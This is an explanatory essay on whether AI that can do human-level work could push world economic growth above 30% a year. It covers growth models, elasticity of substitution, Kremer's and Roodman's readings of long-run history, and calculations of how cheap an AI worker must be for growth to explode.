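# Can automating human-level work make economic growth explode? The models, their assumptions and the bottleneck objections

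## What is explosive growth, and what would human-level AI have to do to cause it?

Economists who write about artificial intelligence use "explosive growth" to mean that world output rises by more than 30% in a year. The usual rate is about a tenth of that. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Even China averaged about 9.5% a year in the decades when it was catching up with richer countries, according to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021).

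The case for taking 30% seriously starts with the supply of labor. A richer economy can build more machines, but it can't order more people, and in rich countries higher incomes have gone with smaller families for over a century. Labor is therefore the input that an economy can't increase by spending more, and its scarcity limits the gains from adding other inputs. If AI systems could do people's work, an economy could spend part of its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output, part of which would pay for still more AI workers. AI would only need to work as well as a capable person to start this loop, provided that firms could build it cheaply and in quantity.

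### The 30% line

The threshold is a convention, and nothing special happens to an economy that crosses it. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) usefully tightens the definition by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and output recovered to 90 the next year, that 50% rise would not count, because output would still be below its earlier peak.

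Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 times the start |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

World output now doubles in about 23 years. If it grew 30% a year, it would multiply about 470 times in that period. Growth of 15% a year would not count as explosive, but it would still be far above any rate on record for the world as a whole. The claim that growth with AI will stay below 30% is therefore much weaker than the claim that little will change.

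### Inputs, returns and substitution

Economists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. In a bakery the inputs are ovens and other equipment (capital, $K$), the bakers' working hours (labor, $L$) and the recipes (technology, $A$). A common textbook form is

$$Y = A K^{1/3} L^{2/3}.$$

Doubling the ovens alone raises output by 26%, because $2^{1/3}$ is about 1.26, and each further oven adds less bread than the one before because the bakers are already busy. Doubling ovens and bakers together doubles the bread, because it amounts to opening a second, identical bakery. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Both bakeries can use the same recipes at once, so an owner who also finds recipes twice as productive gets four times the bread. Davidson makes the same point with factories, and it is why technology has a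 special place in theories of growth.

An input is accumulable if investing output increases it, as is true of ovens but not, today, of bakers. Much of the later argument depends on $d$, the percentage by which output rises when every accumulable input rises by 1% and technology stays fixed. In the formula above, $d$ is one third because only capital accumulates. The economic feedback loop, in which more output pays for more machines and the machines produce more output, therefore weakens with each round. Davidson gives the example of a world that keeps making laptops. The laptops help at first, but eventually there is nobody left to use them.

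If AI systems do the bakers' work, total labor becomes human labor plus AI labor. The AI part grows with investment, so $d$ rises from one third to 1. An extra 1% of ovens and AI bakers then yields 1% more bread, enough to pay for the next 1%, and the loop no longer fades. The true value of $d$ would be a little lower because land and minerals remain in fixed supply. How much lower depends on their importance in production, and Trammell and Korinek (2023) report in their survey of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that natural resources earn less than 5% of income.

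All this assumes that machines can substitute for people, which is a matter of degree. Economists measure that degree with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is high for two brands of butter and zero for left and right shoes, because a spare left shoe is useless on its own. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits total output.

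Some numbers show how much hangs on this. Take an economy in which machines and workers carry equal weight, multiply the machines by 100 and keep the workers the same. (The formula is $Y = (\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho})^{1/\rho}$, with $\rho = (\sigma-1)/\sigma$, and both inputs start at 1.)

- With σ at 0.5, output rises 1.98 times, and no number of machines could ever do more than double it.
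- With σ at 1, it rises 10 times.
- With σ at 2, it rises about 30 times, with no ceiling.

Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) at no more than 1. In many of the models Davidson reviews, the condition for explosive growth is that AI raises σ above 1.

The same number applies to tasks. Davidson gives the example of making a cheese sandwich. However fast machines make bread and cheese, the supply of sandwiches is limited by how fast people can assemble them if that step isn't automated. Economists call essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links", and Jones and Tonetti find that they make growth accelerate very slowly as other tasks are automated.

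### The steady economy that AI would disturb

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that output per person in industrial economies had grown at a roughly constant rate over long periods, and that the labor share, the part of national income that goes to human workers, had also stayed roughly constant. Both regularities, now known as the Kaldor facts, have held up well since. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and workers receive about two thirds of income.

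Trammell and Korinek explain how the two facts fit together. People invest a share of what they produce, so capital grows along with output, but the number of workers does not. This makes workers the scarce input, so the most profitable inventions are those that make each worker more productive. If an hour of work yields 2% more every year, capital per worker and output per worker can both grow by 2% a year, and the shares of income going to capital and labor need not change.

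Machines that replace workers in production would break this arrangement. Growth would no longer depend on each worker becoming more productive, and income would flow to the owners of the machines, so the labor share would fall toward zero. Wages would not necessarily fall too, since a small share of an enormous output can exceed a large share of today's. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall.

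### Growth that speeds up

Suppose three economies each take 20 years to double in size for the first time. The first grows linearly, adding the same amount every year. The second grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. The third grows superexponentially, which means the percentage rises as the economy grows. In this example, it rises in proportion to output to the power 0.25. The table shows how many years each further doubling takes.

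| Doubling | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 40 | 20 | 16.8 |
| Third | 80 | 20 | 14.1 |
| Fourth | 160 | 20 | 11.9 |
| Fifth | 320 | 20 | 10.0 |

The superexponential column follows from

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1.25},$$

where $a$ is a constant. When output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of $2^{0.25}$, or 1.19, so the next doubling takes 16% less time than the last. The doubling times form a shrinking series, and the sum of the whole infinite series is only $1/(1-0.841)$, or about 6.3, times its first term. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 126 years. Mathematicians call the end point a finite-time singularity. Erdil and Besiroglu derive an equation of the same form for an economy with AI workers, with an exponent that exceeds 1 whenever doubling all the accumulable inputs, technology now among them, more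 than doubles output.

Superexponential growth and explosive growth are different, though writers often treat them as the same. Growth in the table's economy is superexponential, but it would not reach 30% a year until around year 110, when output would be more than 4,000 times its starting level. An economy that grew by exactly 30% every year would be explosive from the start, but its growth would only be exponential. Not every superexponential path reaches infinity in finite time. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next, as the robots get better at building robots. The growth rate rises without limit, but the number of robots on any date is finite.

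No one takes the infinity literally, because output needs matter and energy, which are finite. Some people reject the models for this reason. Davidson replies that every model applies only within some range, and that the growth models would stop applying well before the singularity, for instance when the economy reached physical limits.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such an equation to some 2,000 years of population estimates and found that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe this himself. The curve matched population well for three decades, until population began to fall below it around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13.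 November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, sees nothing wrong with the mathematics; the error was to treat a temporary pattern as a permanent law. It seems right to read the AI models the same way. Their equations may be a fair guide for a while, and the question is how far output grows before some assumption fails.

### One worker's quality, and the number of workers

Human-level AI is AI that can do the work of a capable person at a competitive cost, but no better than that person. The more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is broader. Trammell and Korinek define it as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks "at least as well as skilled humans", which includes systems far more capable than us. Our definition imposes a quality cap, meaning that no single AI worker exceeds human quality, though the number of AI workers and their cost can change. Real systems may well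 exceed this cap, but assuming it separates the effect of having very many workers from the effect of having brilliant ones.

An AI system capped at human-level ability might read X-rays exactly as well as an ordinary radiologist. The cap fixes how good each reading is, but hospitals could run ten copies or ten million, and each copy could cost more than the radiologist or a hundredth as much. Cost matters as much as ability here, since employers in most trades would not use an AI that could perfectly replace a worker but cost a million dollars a year.

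Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and that this capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for one AI worker costs about $15,000. In their model, an economy that invests a fifth of its output and makes no technical progress would pass 30% growth at about that price.

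Both calculations use the same estimate of the brain's computing power, $10^{15}$ operations a second, and assume that AI software is as efficient as the brain. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing for the same work, the number of researchers would fall from 10 million to 100,000, and the $15,000 worker would cost $1.5 million. Cheaper chips could eventually make up the difference, but its size would determine whether growth took off when human-level AI arrived or many years later.

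### Production, research and desk work

"AI automates work" can mean several things, and they have different consequences for growth.

Automating production means that machines make goods and services, including more machines. If a robot earns enough in a year to pay for one more robot, and its owners reinvest 40% of that while 10% of robots wear out, the stock of robots grows by 30% a year, even without new ideas. According to Trammell and Korinek, fast growth from this source follows under almost any standard assumptions.

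Automating research means that AI makes the discoveries while people still produce the goods and services. This creates a technological feedback loop, in which better technology makes research more productive, which improves technology further. Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research, $r$, which is the number of times productivity doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. It also depends on how well researchers can work in parallel, which economists capture with an exponent on research effort, λ. This exponent is below 1 when doubling the number of researchers at one moment less than doubles the rate of discovery. Trammell and Korinek are much less sure of the outcome in this case. Automated research might raise growth only moderately or temporarily, though it could also hasten the invention of machines that automate production.

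Automating only cognitive work would automate part of production and part of research. Such AI could write software, keep accounts and design experiments, but people would still have to lay bricks and handle test tubes. Davidson concludes that explosive growth would need AI that speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and putting new technology to use. Trammell and Korinek's definition of AGI, by contrast, covers only cognitive tasks, so a system could meet it while people still built every data center by hand.

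## Why did growth speed up for centuries and then settle at a steady rate?

The case that AI workers could make growth accelerate rests partly on a claim about the past. For most of history, on this account, a society that grew more food ended up with more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth sped up until richer societies began having fewer children. If AI could do people's work, more output would again lead to more workers, with AI workers in place of children.

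### More people, more ideas, more food

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) built this loop from two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population rises whenever income per person is above a subsistence level and falls whenever it is below, so better farming eventually leads to more people at the same income. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. Everyone can use all of these ideas, because an invention takes the same work to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

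The algebra is short. With a fixed amount of land, let output be $Y = AP^{\alpha}$, where $A$ is technology, $P$ is population and $\alpha$ is below 1 because people crowd the land. Income per head is then $AP^{\alpha-1}$. Malthus's assumption keeps it constant, which requires population to grow $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology. If technology grows at the rate $cP$, where $c$ is each person's research productivity, then

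$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{c}{1-\alpha}\,P.$$

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before.

Kremer checked the prediction against estimates of world population going back a million years.

| Period | Population growth per year |
|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | under 0.00073% |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% |
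| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% |
| 1960s | 2.0% |

In his main regression, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and the line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the loop requires. If technology had advanced regardless of population, the slope would have been zero.

His other test compares populations that had almost no contact with one another from around 10,000 BC, when melting ice flooded the land bridges between the continents, until about 1500. If their regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and so should have advanced faster.

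| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and calendars, Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometers, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the probability of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24.

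That evidence is suggestive, but it covers only four regions. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect. The model fits the ranking better than the magnitudes. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted a population density for the Americas about a sixth of the estimated one, and it needed a value of $c/(1-\alpha)$ roughly six times what his population regression implied.

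### A curve through 12,000 years of output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, took the idea from population to total world output. He multiplied population estimates by estimates of income per head, assuming a subsistence income of $400 a year in 10,000 BC, and fitted a model that is, informally,

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = sY^{B} + \delta + \text{random shock}.$$

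Here $s$ reflects investment and $\delta$ depreciation. Growth is exponential if the exponent $B$ is zero, but superexponential and headed for a finite-time singularity if $B$ is positive. Kremer's loop has $B = 1$. The shocks arrive continuously and affect later growth, so a plague that shrinks output also slows the growth that follows. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a curve to the data and treated deviations from it as unrelated errors.

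Roodman's preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Starting from output in 2019, his model gives a median date of 2047 for the singularity. When he extended the data back a million years, the median became 2060 with annual data since 1950 and 2041 with data by decade for the same period.

When Roodman added natural resources that production depletes, the same accelerating system collapsed instead of exploding. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory implies.

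The fitted curve also overstates recent growth. Without the shocks and depreciation, a curve of this kind implies a growth rate of $1/(B \times \text{years left})$. With $B$ at 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, that comes to 6.5% for 2019 and nearly 9% for 2026. Output grew about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, and the IMF forecasts 3.1% for 2026. In his own checks, Roodman found that output was above the model's predictions in the first century of the Industrial Revolution and has been below them since 1960.

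### How good are the data?

The most thorough critique is Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that the rise continued an older trend. He thinks a one-off transition fits the data at least as well, and that most of the premodern figures are extremely unreliable.

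Kremer and Roodman both rely on a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the atlas's figures for most countries before 1500 "little more than guesses". Roodman's output series is even more speculative, because he assumed that income per head rose along with population between the few early dates with income estimates.

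Kremer anticipated part of this. He argued that random errors would work against him, because an estimate that is too low in one century makes growth into the next look too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. His argument holds for random errors, but not for a misconception shared by the people who made the estimates. Roodman reran his model with the oldest output figures cut or raised by a factor of about 2.7 and the newer ones by progressively less, and the median date only moved between 2043 and 2050. This is only partly reassuring, because a smooth adjustment can't reveal whether output really followed a smooth curve or rose in steps.

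In his reply to Garfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether $B$ equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to a singularity. He also complained that critics seldom state their alternatives precisely enough to compare how well they fit. But he conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over. Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative is that growth within each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, still considers the record a reasonable though ambiguous fit with the loop.

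Population growth must have been far slower in the distant past than in modern times, even allowing for any plausible error in the atlas's estimates. If population had grown 1% a year to reach the estimated 170 million in the year 1, there would have been only two people in about 1835 BC. The data are too poor to tell us whether growth sped up smoothly or in two or three jumps.

### Why the loop broke

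In the simple version of Kremer's model, population adjusts immediately to the number of people the land can feed. Real populations take time to grow. As technological progress sped up, it began to outpace population growth, so income per head rose instead of the gains being absorbed by a larger population. Parents with higher incomes then had fewer children. Economists usually attribute this to the rising value of parents' time and the growing rewards of educating a few children well.

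Davidson dates this demographic transition to around 1880 in the leading economies. Roodman reports that births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. More output still funded more machines and research, but it no longer led to more people, and without extra workers the returns to machines and technology were too weak to keep growth accelerating.

That explains why the acceleration stopped. It doesn't yet explain why growth then held at about 2% per person in the leading economies, when it might have faded away. The usual answer is the semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas drive growth but get harder to find. In the form that Erdil and Besiroglu use,

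$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\phi} R^{\lambda},$$

where $R$ is research effort, $\theta$ is a constant and $\phi$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For productivity to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, so $R^{\lambda}$ has to grow exactly as fast as $A^{\phi}$. Writing $g$ for a growth rate, that means

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\, g_R = r\, g_R.$$

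Productivity growth equals the returns to research times the growth of research effort. A larger research workforce raises the level of productivity, but productivity keeps growing only if the workforce keeps growing.

Erdil and Besiroglu take $r$ for the whole US economy from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose estimate works out at about 0.32. At that value, each time productivity doubles, sustaining the same growth rate takes nearly nine times the research effort. US research effort has grown by roughly 4% a year, so productivity should grow by $0.32 \times 4\%$, or 1.3%. Capital accumulates as productivity rises, so if capital earns a third of income, output per worker should grow by about 1.9% a year, close to the actual record. Bloom and colleagues derived their estimate from the same history of productivity and research effort, so this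 agreement is not an independent test. The estimate of $r$ also depends on how one measures research effort. Roodman gets about 0.25 when he adjusts research spending for consumer prices instead of researchers' wages.

If research effort stopped growing, productivity growth in this example would halve within 25 years and keep falling. The steady growth of the past century therefore depended on research effort growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of raising productivity, and slower population growth could bring the rate down. It is a little odd that the rate has held so steady. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while economic growth per person barely changed. Research effort can outgrow population for a long time if a rising share of people go into research, but that share can't rise forever.

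The model is attractive because one equation covers both eras. Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model implies the lack of acceleration since 1880, and that growth would speed up if output again created more researchers. In the Malthusian case, growth accelerates when $r$ exceeds land's share of output, a special case of the condition $r + d > 1$. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of that share. The modern $r$ of 0.32 would narrowly miss the condition if land's share were one third, but would comfortably meet it if the share were one quarter. Kremer's attempt to fit both eras implies a much higher $r$, about 2, because he assumed that research effort grows only as fast as population.

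### If something else caused the Industrial Revolution

Many economic historians see institutions as the main cause of growth. Secure property, open markets and governments that tolerate disruption give people a reason to invent and invest, and a large population without them may achieve little. Kremer notes the low research output of populous countries such as China and India, and he allows that institutions may explain most of the differences between countries, or between one century and the next. But he argues that these differences average out over very long periods, while the effect of population accumulates. If the institutional account is closer to the truth, growth could stay slow despite millions of AI researchers wherever laws and organizations kept their ideas from being used. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this account as a reason to be less confident that a bigger workforce is enough.

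Others emphasize energy. Before coal, the same land had to supply heat, animal feed and timber, and coal freed Britain from that limit. On this view, an AI workforce would speed up growth only as much as the power supply allowed, much as food once limited population.

The Industrial Revolution may instead have been a single transition, from a world without systematic science and industry to a world with them. In that case, AI has no long trend to restore, but another jump is still possible. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Roodman discusses, models history as a series of separate exponential phases, each much faster than the last, and projects a next phase in which output doubles in days or weeks. With so few past phases to go on, this projection is closer to speculation than a forecast.

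I think history would give the AI argument moderate support if so much didn't depend on a single break. Growth stopped accelerating in the same era that births stopped rising with income, as the loop implies, but schooling, government and energy sources were also changing.

History is an even weaker guide to how fast growth could get. Under the old feedback loop, world population growth never rose much above 2% a year, because raising a new worker takes most of two decades. No past economy could manufacture workers, so a figure like 30% annual growth has to come from the models. Erdil and Besiroglu find their argument persuasive even if semi-endogenous theory is wrong about the past, because the argument depends on how output responds when investment can increase every input, including labor.

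## Can adding human-level AI workers make growth explode without new ideas?

If invention stopped but the world already had AI that could do any job as well as a capable person, economies could still grow by building more machines and AI workers. Their growth rate would depend on how much output each dollar of that investment added.

### What changes when machines can replace workers

In the ordinary growth model, capital grows by what people save and shrinks by what wears out:

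$$\frac{dK}{dt} = sY - \delta K.$$

Here $s$ is the share of output that people save and invest, and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With labor and technology fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the last, but the amount of capital that wears out grows in proportion to the number of machines. An economy that saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year stops growing once its capital is worth four years of output, because all its saving then goes into replacing worn-out capital.

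If machines can do everything that workers do, output in the simplest version becomes

$$Y = AK + BL,$$

where $A$ is what one machine produces in a year and $B$ is what one worker produces. Trammell and Korinek read $A$ as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The growth rate of capital is now $s(A + BL/K) - \delta$. As machines multiply, $BL/K$ shrinks toward zero and growth settles at $sA - \delta$. Economists call this an AK model. Models of the kind date from the 1980s, when, as the Foundation for American Innovation recounts, theorists wanted to explain why growth in rich countries had not died away.

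An example economy uses the robots from the first section, each of which earns its own price in a year. The economy saves 40% of its output, 10% of its robots wear out each year, and robots produce a tenth of output at the start.

| Year | Output | Growth over the next year | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 39% | 90% |
| 5 | 453 | 32% | 20% |
| 10 | 1,762 | 31% | 5% |
| 20 | 24,676 | 30% | 0.4% |

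Workers together earn 90 in every row, so their share falls sharply even though their pay isn't cut. Growth is fast but only exponential, because a robot builds no more robots in year 20 than in year 0. If better robots raised $A$ by 2% a year, $sA$ would double from 40% to 80% in 35 years and growth would be superexponential. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to shift toward improving machines, since that pays better than improving workers once machines are plentiful.

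The machines need not be perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek find the same pattern of fast growth and a vanishing labor share whenever σ is above 1. Robots might not even have to replace people in every industry. Suppose robots could build more robots without people, while consumer goods still needed people and followed the textbook formula with capital's exponent at one third. If the number of robots grew by 30% a year, consumption would grow by about 10% a year and the labor share in consumer goods would stay at two thirds. This result is fragile, because if σ in consumer goods were below 1, the shortage of workers would hold consumption back again.

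Partial automation raises growth less when there are no new ideas. In a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* uses as a starting point, output per person grows at $g/(1-\alpha)$, where $g$ is the growth rate of technology and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. With $g$ at 1.3%, raising $\alpha$ from one third to 0.9 raises growth from 2% to 13%. But if $g$ is zero, growth eventually falls to zero for any $\alpha$ below 1. Scarce land would also eventually bring growth to zero, even with full automation, but very slowly. If land received 5% of income, a tenfold increase in capital would lower output per machine by only 11%.

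Growth in an AK economy isn't necessarily explosive either. In 2019 the United States produced about $0.29 of output a year for each dollar of capital. If $A$ were 0.29, saving 20% of output would give growth of less than 6% a year, even before subtracting depreciation. Human-level AI makes growth explosive only if it raises output per dollar of capital severalfold.

### Hanson's model

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) was an early attempt to put numbers on this. He chose cautious assumptions. The exponents on labor, ordinary computers and other capital are 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5, so doubling every input raises output by only about 71%. General technology improves by 1% a year regardless of the economy, and population grows by 1.5%. AI workers do the same work as people but cost money to build, like any other computer, and the price of computers halves every two years.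 The model also assumes that capital never wears out.

While AI workers are too expensive to be worth buying, growth in this model is

$$g = \frac{g_A + \alpha n + \gamma p}{1-\beta-\gamma},$$

where $g_A$ is the growth of technology, $n$ is population growth, $p$ is the rate at which computer prices fall (35% a year), and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the exponents on labor, computers and other capital. The result is 4.3% a year. Once AI workers dominate the workforce, labor behaves like computers. The 0.25 moves from $\alpha$ to $\gamma$, and growth jumps to 45%. That is a continuous rate, equivalent to output doubling every 18 months.

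Falling computer prices account for about 41 of those 45 percentage points. If computer prices halved every four years, growth would be 25%, or 28% with compounding over the year, which is just below the threshold for explosive growth. If computer prices stopped falling and general technology stopped improving, growth would be zero. Hanson's result depends on continuing progress in hardware, so it can't show that AI workers would be enough without new ideas.

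The result holds up well in other respects. When Hanson reserves a fifth of labor's old exponent for jobs that only people can do, output still doubles every 27 months. In another version, AI takes over one type of job at a time, starting where people's advantage is smallest, and the change is still quick. If output per person is growing by 22% a year and people's advantage is three times larger in the 75th-percentile job than in the 25th, AI can go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.

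### How cheap must an AI worker be?

Erdil and Besiroglu keep both technology and hardware prices fixed, which makes theirs the better test. Output is $Y = AL^{0.7}K^{0.3}$, where $L$ now counts people and AI workers together. Each AI worker costs $c$ dollars to build. A fraction $f$ of investment goes to AI workers and the rest to other capital, so, leaving out wear,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{sfY}{c}, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = s(1-f)Y.$$

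In the long run AI workers far outnumber people, and both stocks grow at the same rate. Call the total value of the two stocks $W$. Then AI workers make up $fW$ of it, which buys $fW/c$ workers, and other capital makes up $(1-f)W$. Putting these into the production function gives a growth rate of

$$g = \frac{sY}{W} = sA\,c^{-0.7} f^{0.7}(1-f)^{0.3}.$$

This is highest when $f$ is 0.7, where the last two factors multiply to 0.54. To find $A$, Erdil and Besiroglu use the US economy of 2019, with $20 trillion of output, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, and get about 2,337. So $g$ is roughly $1{,}262\,s\,c^{-0.7}$, and for growth of at least 30%,

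$$c \le \$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}.$$

The parameters listed in their main text give about $165,000 instead, because they include a labor force of 165 million, while the derivation in their appendix uses 180 million. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Their $15,000 AI worker passes this test at a saving rate of 20%, which is common in Western countries. They reached that price by dividing the brain's estimated $10^{15}$ operations a second by the computing that 2023 chips provided per dollar. But their computing figure spreads the cost of a chip over three years of work, so $15,000 is the price of one worker for one year, whereas the formula needs the price of the equipment. Their own inputs (a $30,000 chip that performs $4 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time) imply that the chips alone cost about $19,000 per worker, which raises the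 required saving rate to 23%.

Wear matters more, because if equipment loses 30% of its value each year, the economy has to save twice as much to grow at the same rate. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that East Asian countries have saved 40% of their income. Delays also slow growth, but less. In their equation for delayed investment, an average lag of one year would cut a 30% growth rate to about 24%.

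### Workers without much equipment

If each AI worker costs $15,000, a dollar of investment in this model yields $1.50 of output a year, about five times as much as today. Most of that gain comes from using much less capital per worker. On the model's long-run path, each AI worker has about $6,400 of other capital, compared with about $389,000 per US worker in 2019. Each AI worker produces $32,000 a year, compared with $111,000 for a worker in 2019.

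The formula allows this because it sets σ between workers and other capital at 1, so cheap labor can always make up for missing machinery. Erdil and Besiroglu cite US estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 elsewhere in their paper. With everything else unchanged, including the 20% saving rate, growth before depreciation would be about 17% with σ at 0.7 and 11% at 0.5. If every AI worker needed as much equipment as an American worker has now, growth would be 5.5%, and making AI workers free would barely raise it.

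This seems to be the test's most serious weakness. Some of the equipment gap would be easy to close, since the national total includes homes, which AI workers don't need, and factories could run all night. But cutting equipment per worker by about 98% is far outside the data behind the formula. Whether growth could reach 30% without new ideas therefore depends a good deal on how quickly the economy could reproduce ordinary factories and power plants.

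Erdil and Besiroglu note that bodies for physical work cost extra. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost about $100,000 in 2015, and adding that to every AI worker would push the required saving rate above 80%. They also note that their calculation assumes chip prices stay the same regardless of demand. At a 20% saving rate, a US economy of the size in that calculation would spend $2.8 trillion a year on AI workers. The world now spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and the research group Epoch AI thinks that speeding up the production of computing power much further would take dramatic economic changes.

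When population doubles, the new people consume the extra output, but the extra output from AI workers would have to go to existing people, making them richer. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that making people richer is harder without better products. They answer that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents of their country would multiply output many times over, using goods that already exist.

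### The same test at 2026 prices

The answer varies widely across current hardware. At the cheap end, Epoch AI finds that Google's TPU v6e chip provides $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ bit-operations per second per dollar. If we count an operation on 8-bit numbers as eight bit-operations, and again assume that chips are busy 40% of the time, the chips for one brain-sized worker cost about $5,600 and the required saving rate falls to 10%.

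Buildings, networks and power add to that cost. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, Nvidia's GB200 chip cost a large cloud company $1.86 an hour to own in July 2026, or about $16,300 a year. The chip performs roughly $5 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second, enough for two workers if 40% of that capacity is used. Over four years each worker would cost about $32,600. That figure is on the high side because it includes some running costs. It implies a saving rate of 34%.

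Newer chips may narrow the gap. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early samples of Nvidia's next system ran one AI model at five times the GB200's performance per dollar. If that held for all work, the 34% would fall to 11%.

The computing power an AI worker needs is much less certain than the price of chips. Each tenfold increase in that computing power multiplies the required saving rate by five.

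| Operations per second per worker | Saving needed, cheap estimate | Saving needed, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ | 2% | 7% |
| $10^{15}$ | 10% | 34% |
| $10^{16}$ | 50% | impossible |
| $10^{17}$ | impossible | impossible |

These rates leave out wear and keep σ at 1, so they favor explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu treat $10^{16}$ as the high end of the estimates for the brain and accept that explosive growth looked unlikely at that level with 2023 prices. AI software less efficient than the brain would need even more.

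Another approach compares the amount of text that AI systems process with the amount a person reads, thinks and writes in a day. Epoch AI used it in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) to estimate that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers. Trammell and Korinek's brain-based method gives 10 million for all the world's Nvidia chips, so the text-based method implies that each worker needs much less computing. But Epoch AI's estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and those tasks may need the least computing.

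The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks of math, science and games, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that pace, an AI worker that was a hundred times too expensive would become affordable in under two years. But much of the fall comes from better software, which is the kind of new idea this exercise rules out, and benchmark problems are much narrower than jobs.

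### If AI workers stay expensive

Ordinary economic growth could eventually make even expensive AI workers profitable. Trammell and Korinek suppose that an economy can turn capital into either equipment for workers or robots that replace them. Robots are a poor investment while wages are low. As technology improves in the usual way, wages rise but the price of a robot does not, so eventually an owner earns more by investing in a robot than in more equipment. If capital's exponent in the production function is one third, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot.

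Under that condition, a robot that could do everything a worker does and never wore out would have been worth building in the US in 2019 at any price below about $778,000. If capital per worker grew by 2% a year, a $1.5 million robot would become worth building after about 33 years, and a $10 million one after about 130. The argument requires no breakthrough in robotics beyond the ability to build such a machine at some price, but it does require ordinary technical progress, because wages stop rising if technology is completely fixed.

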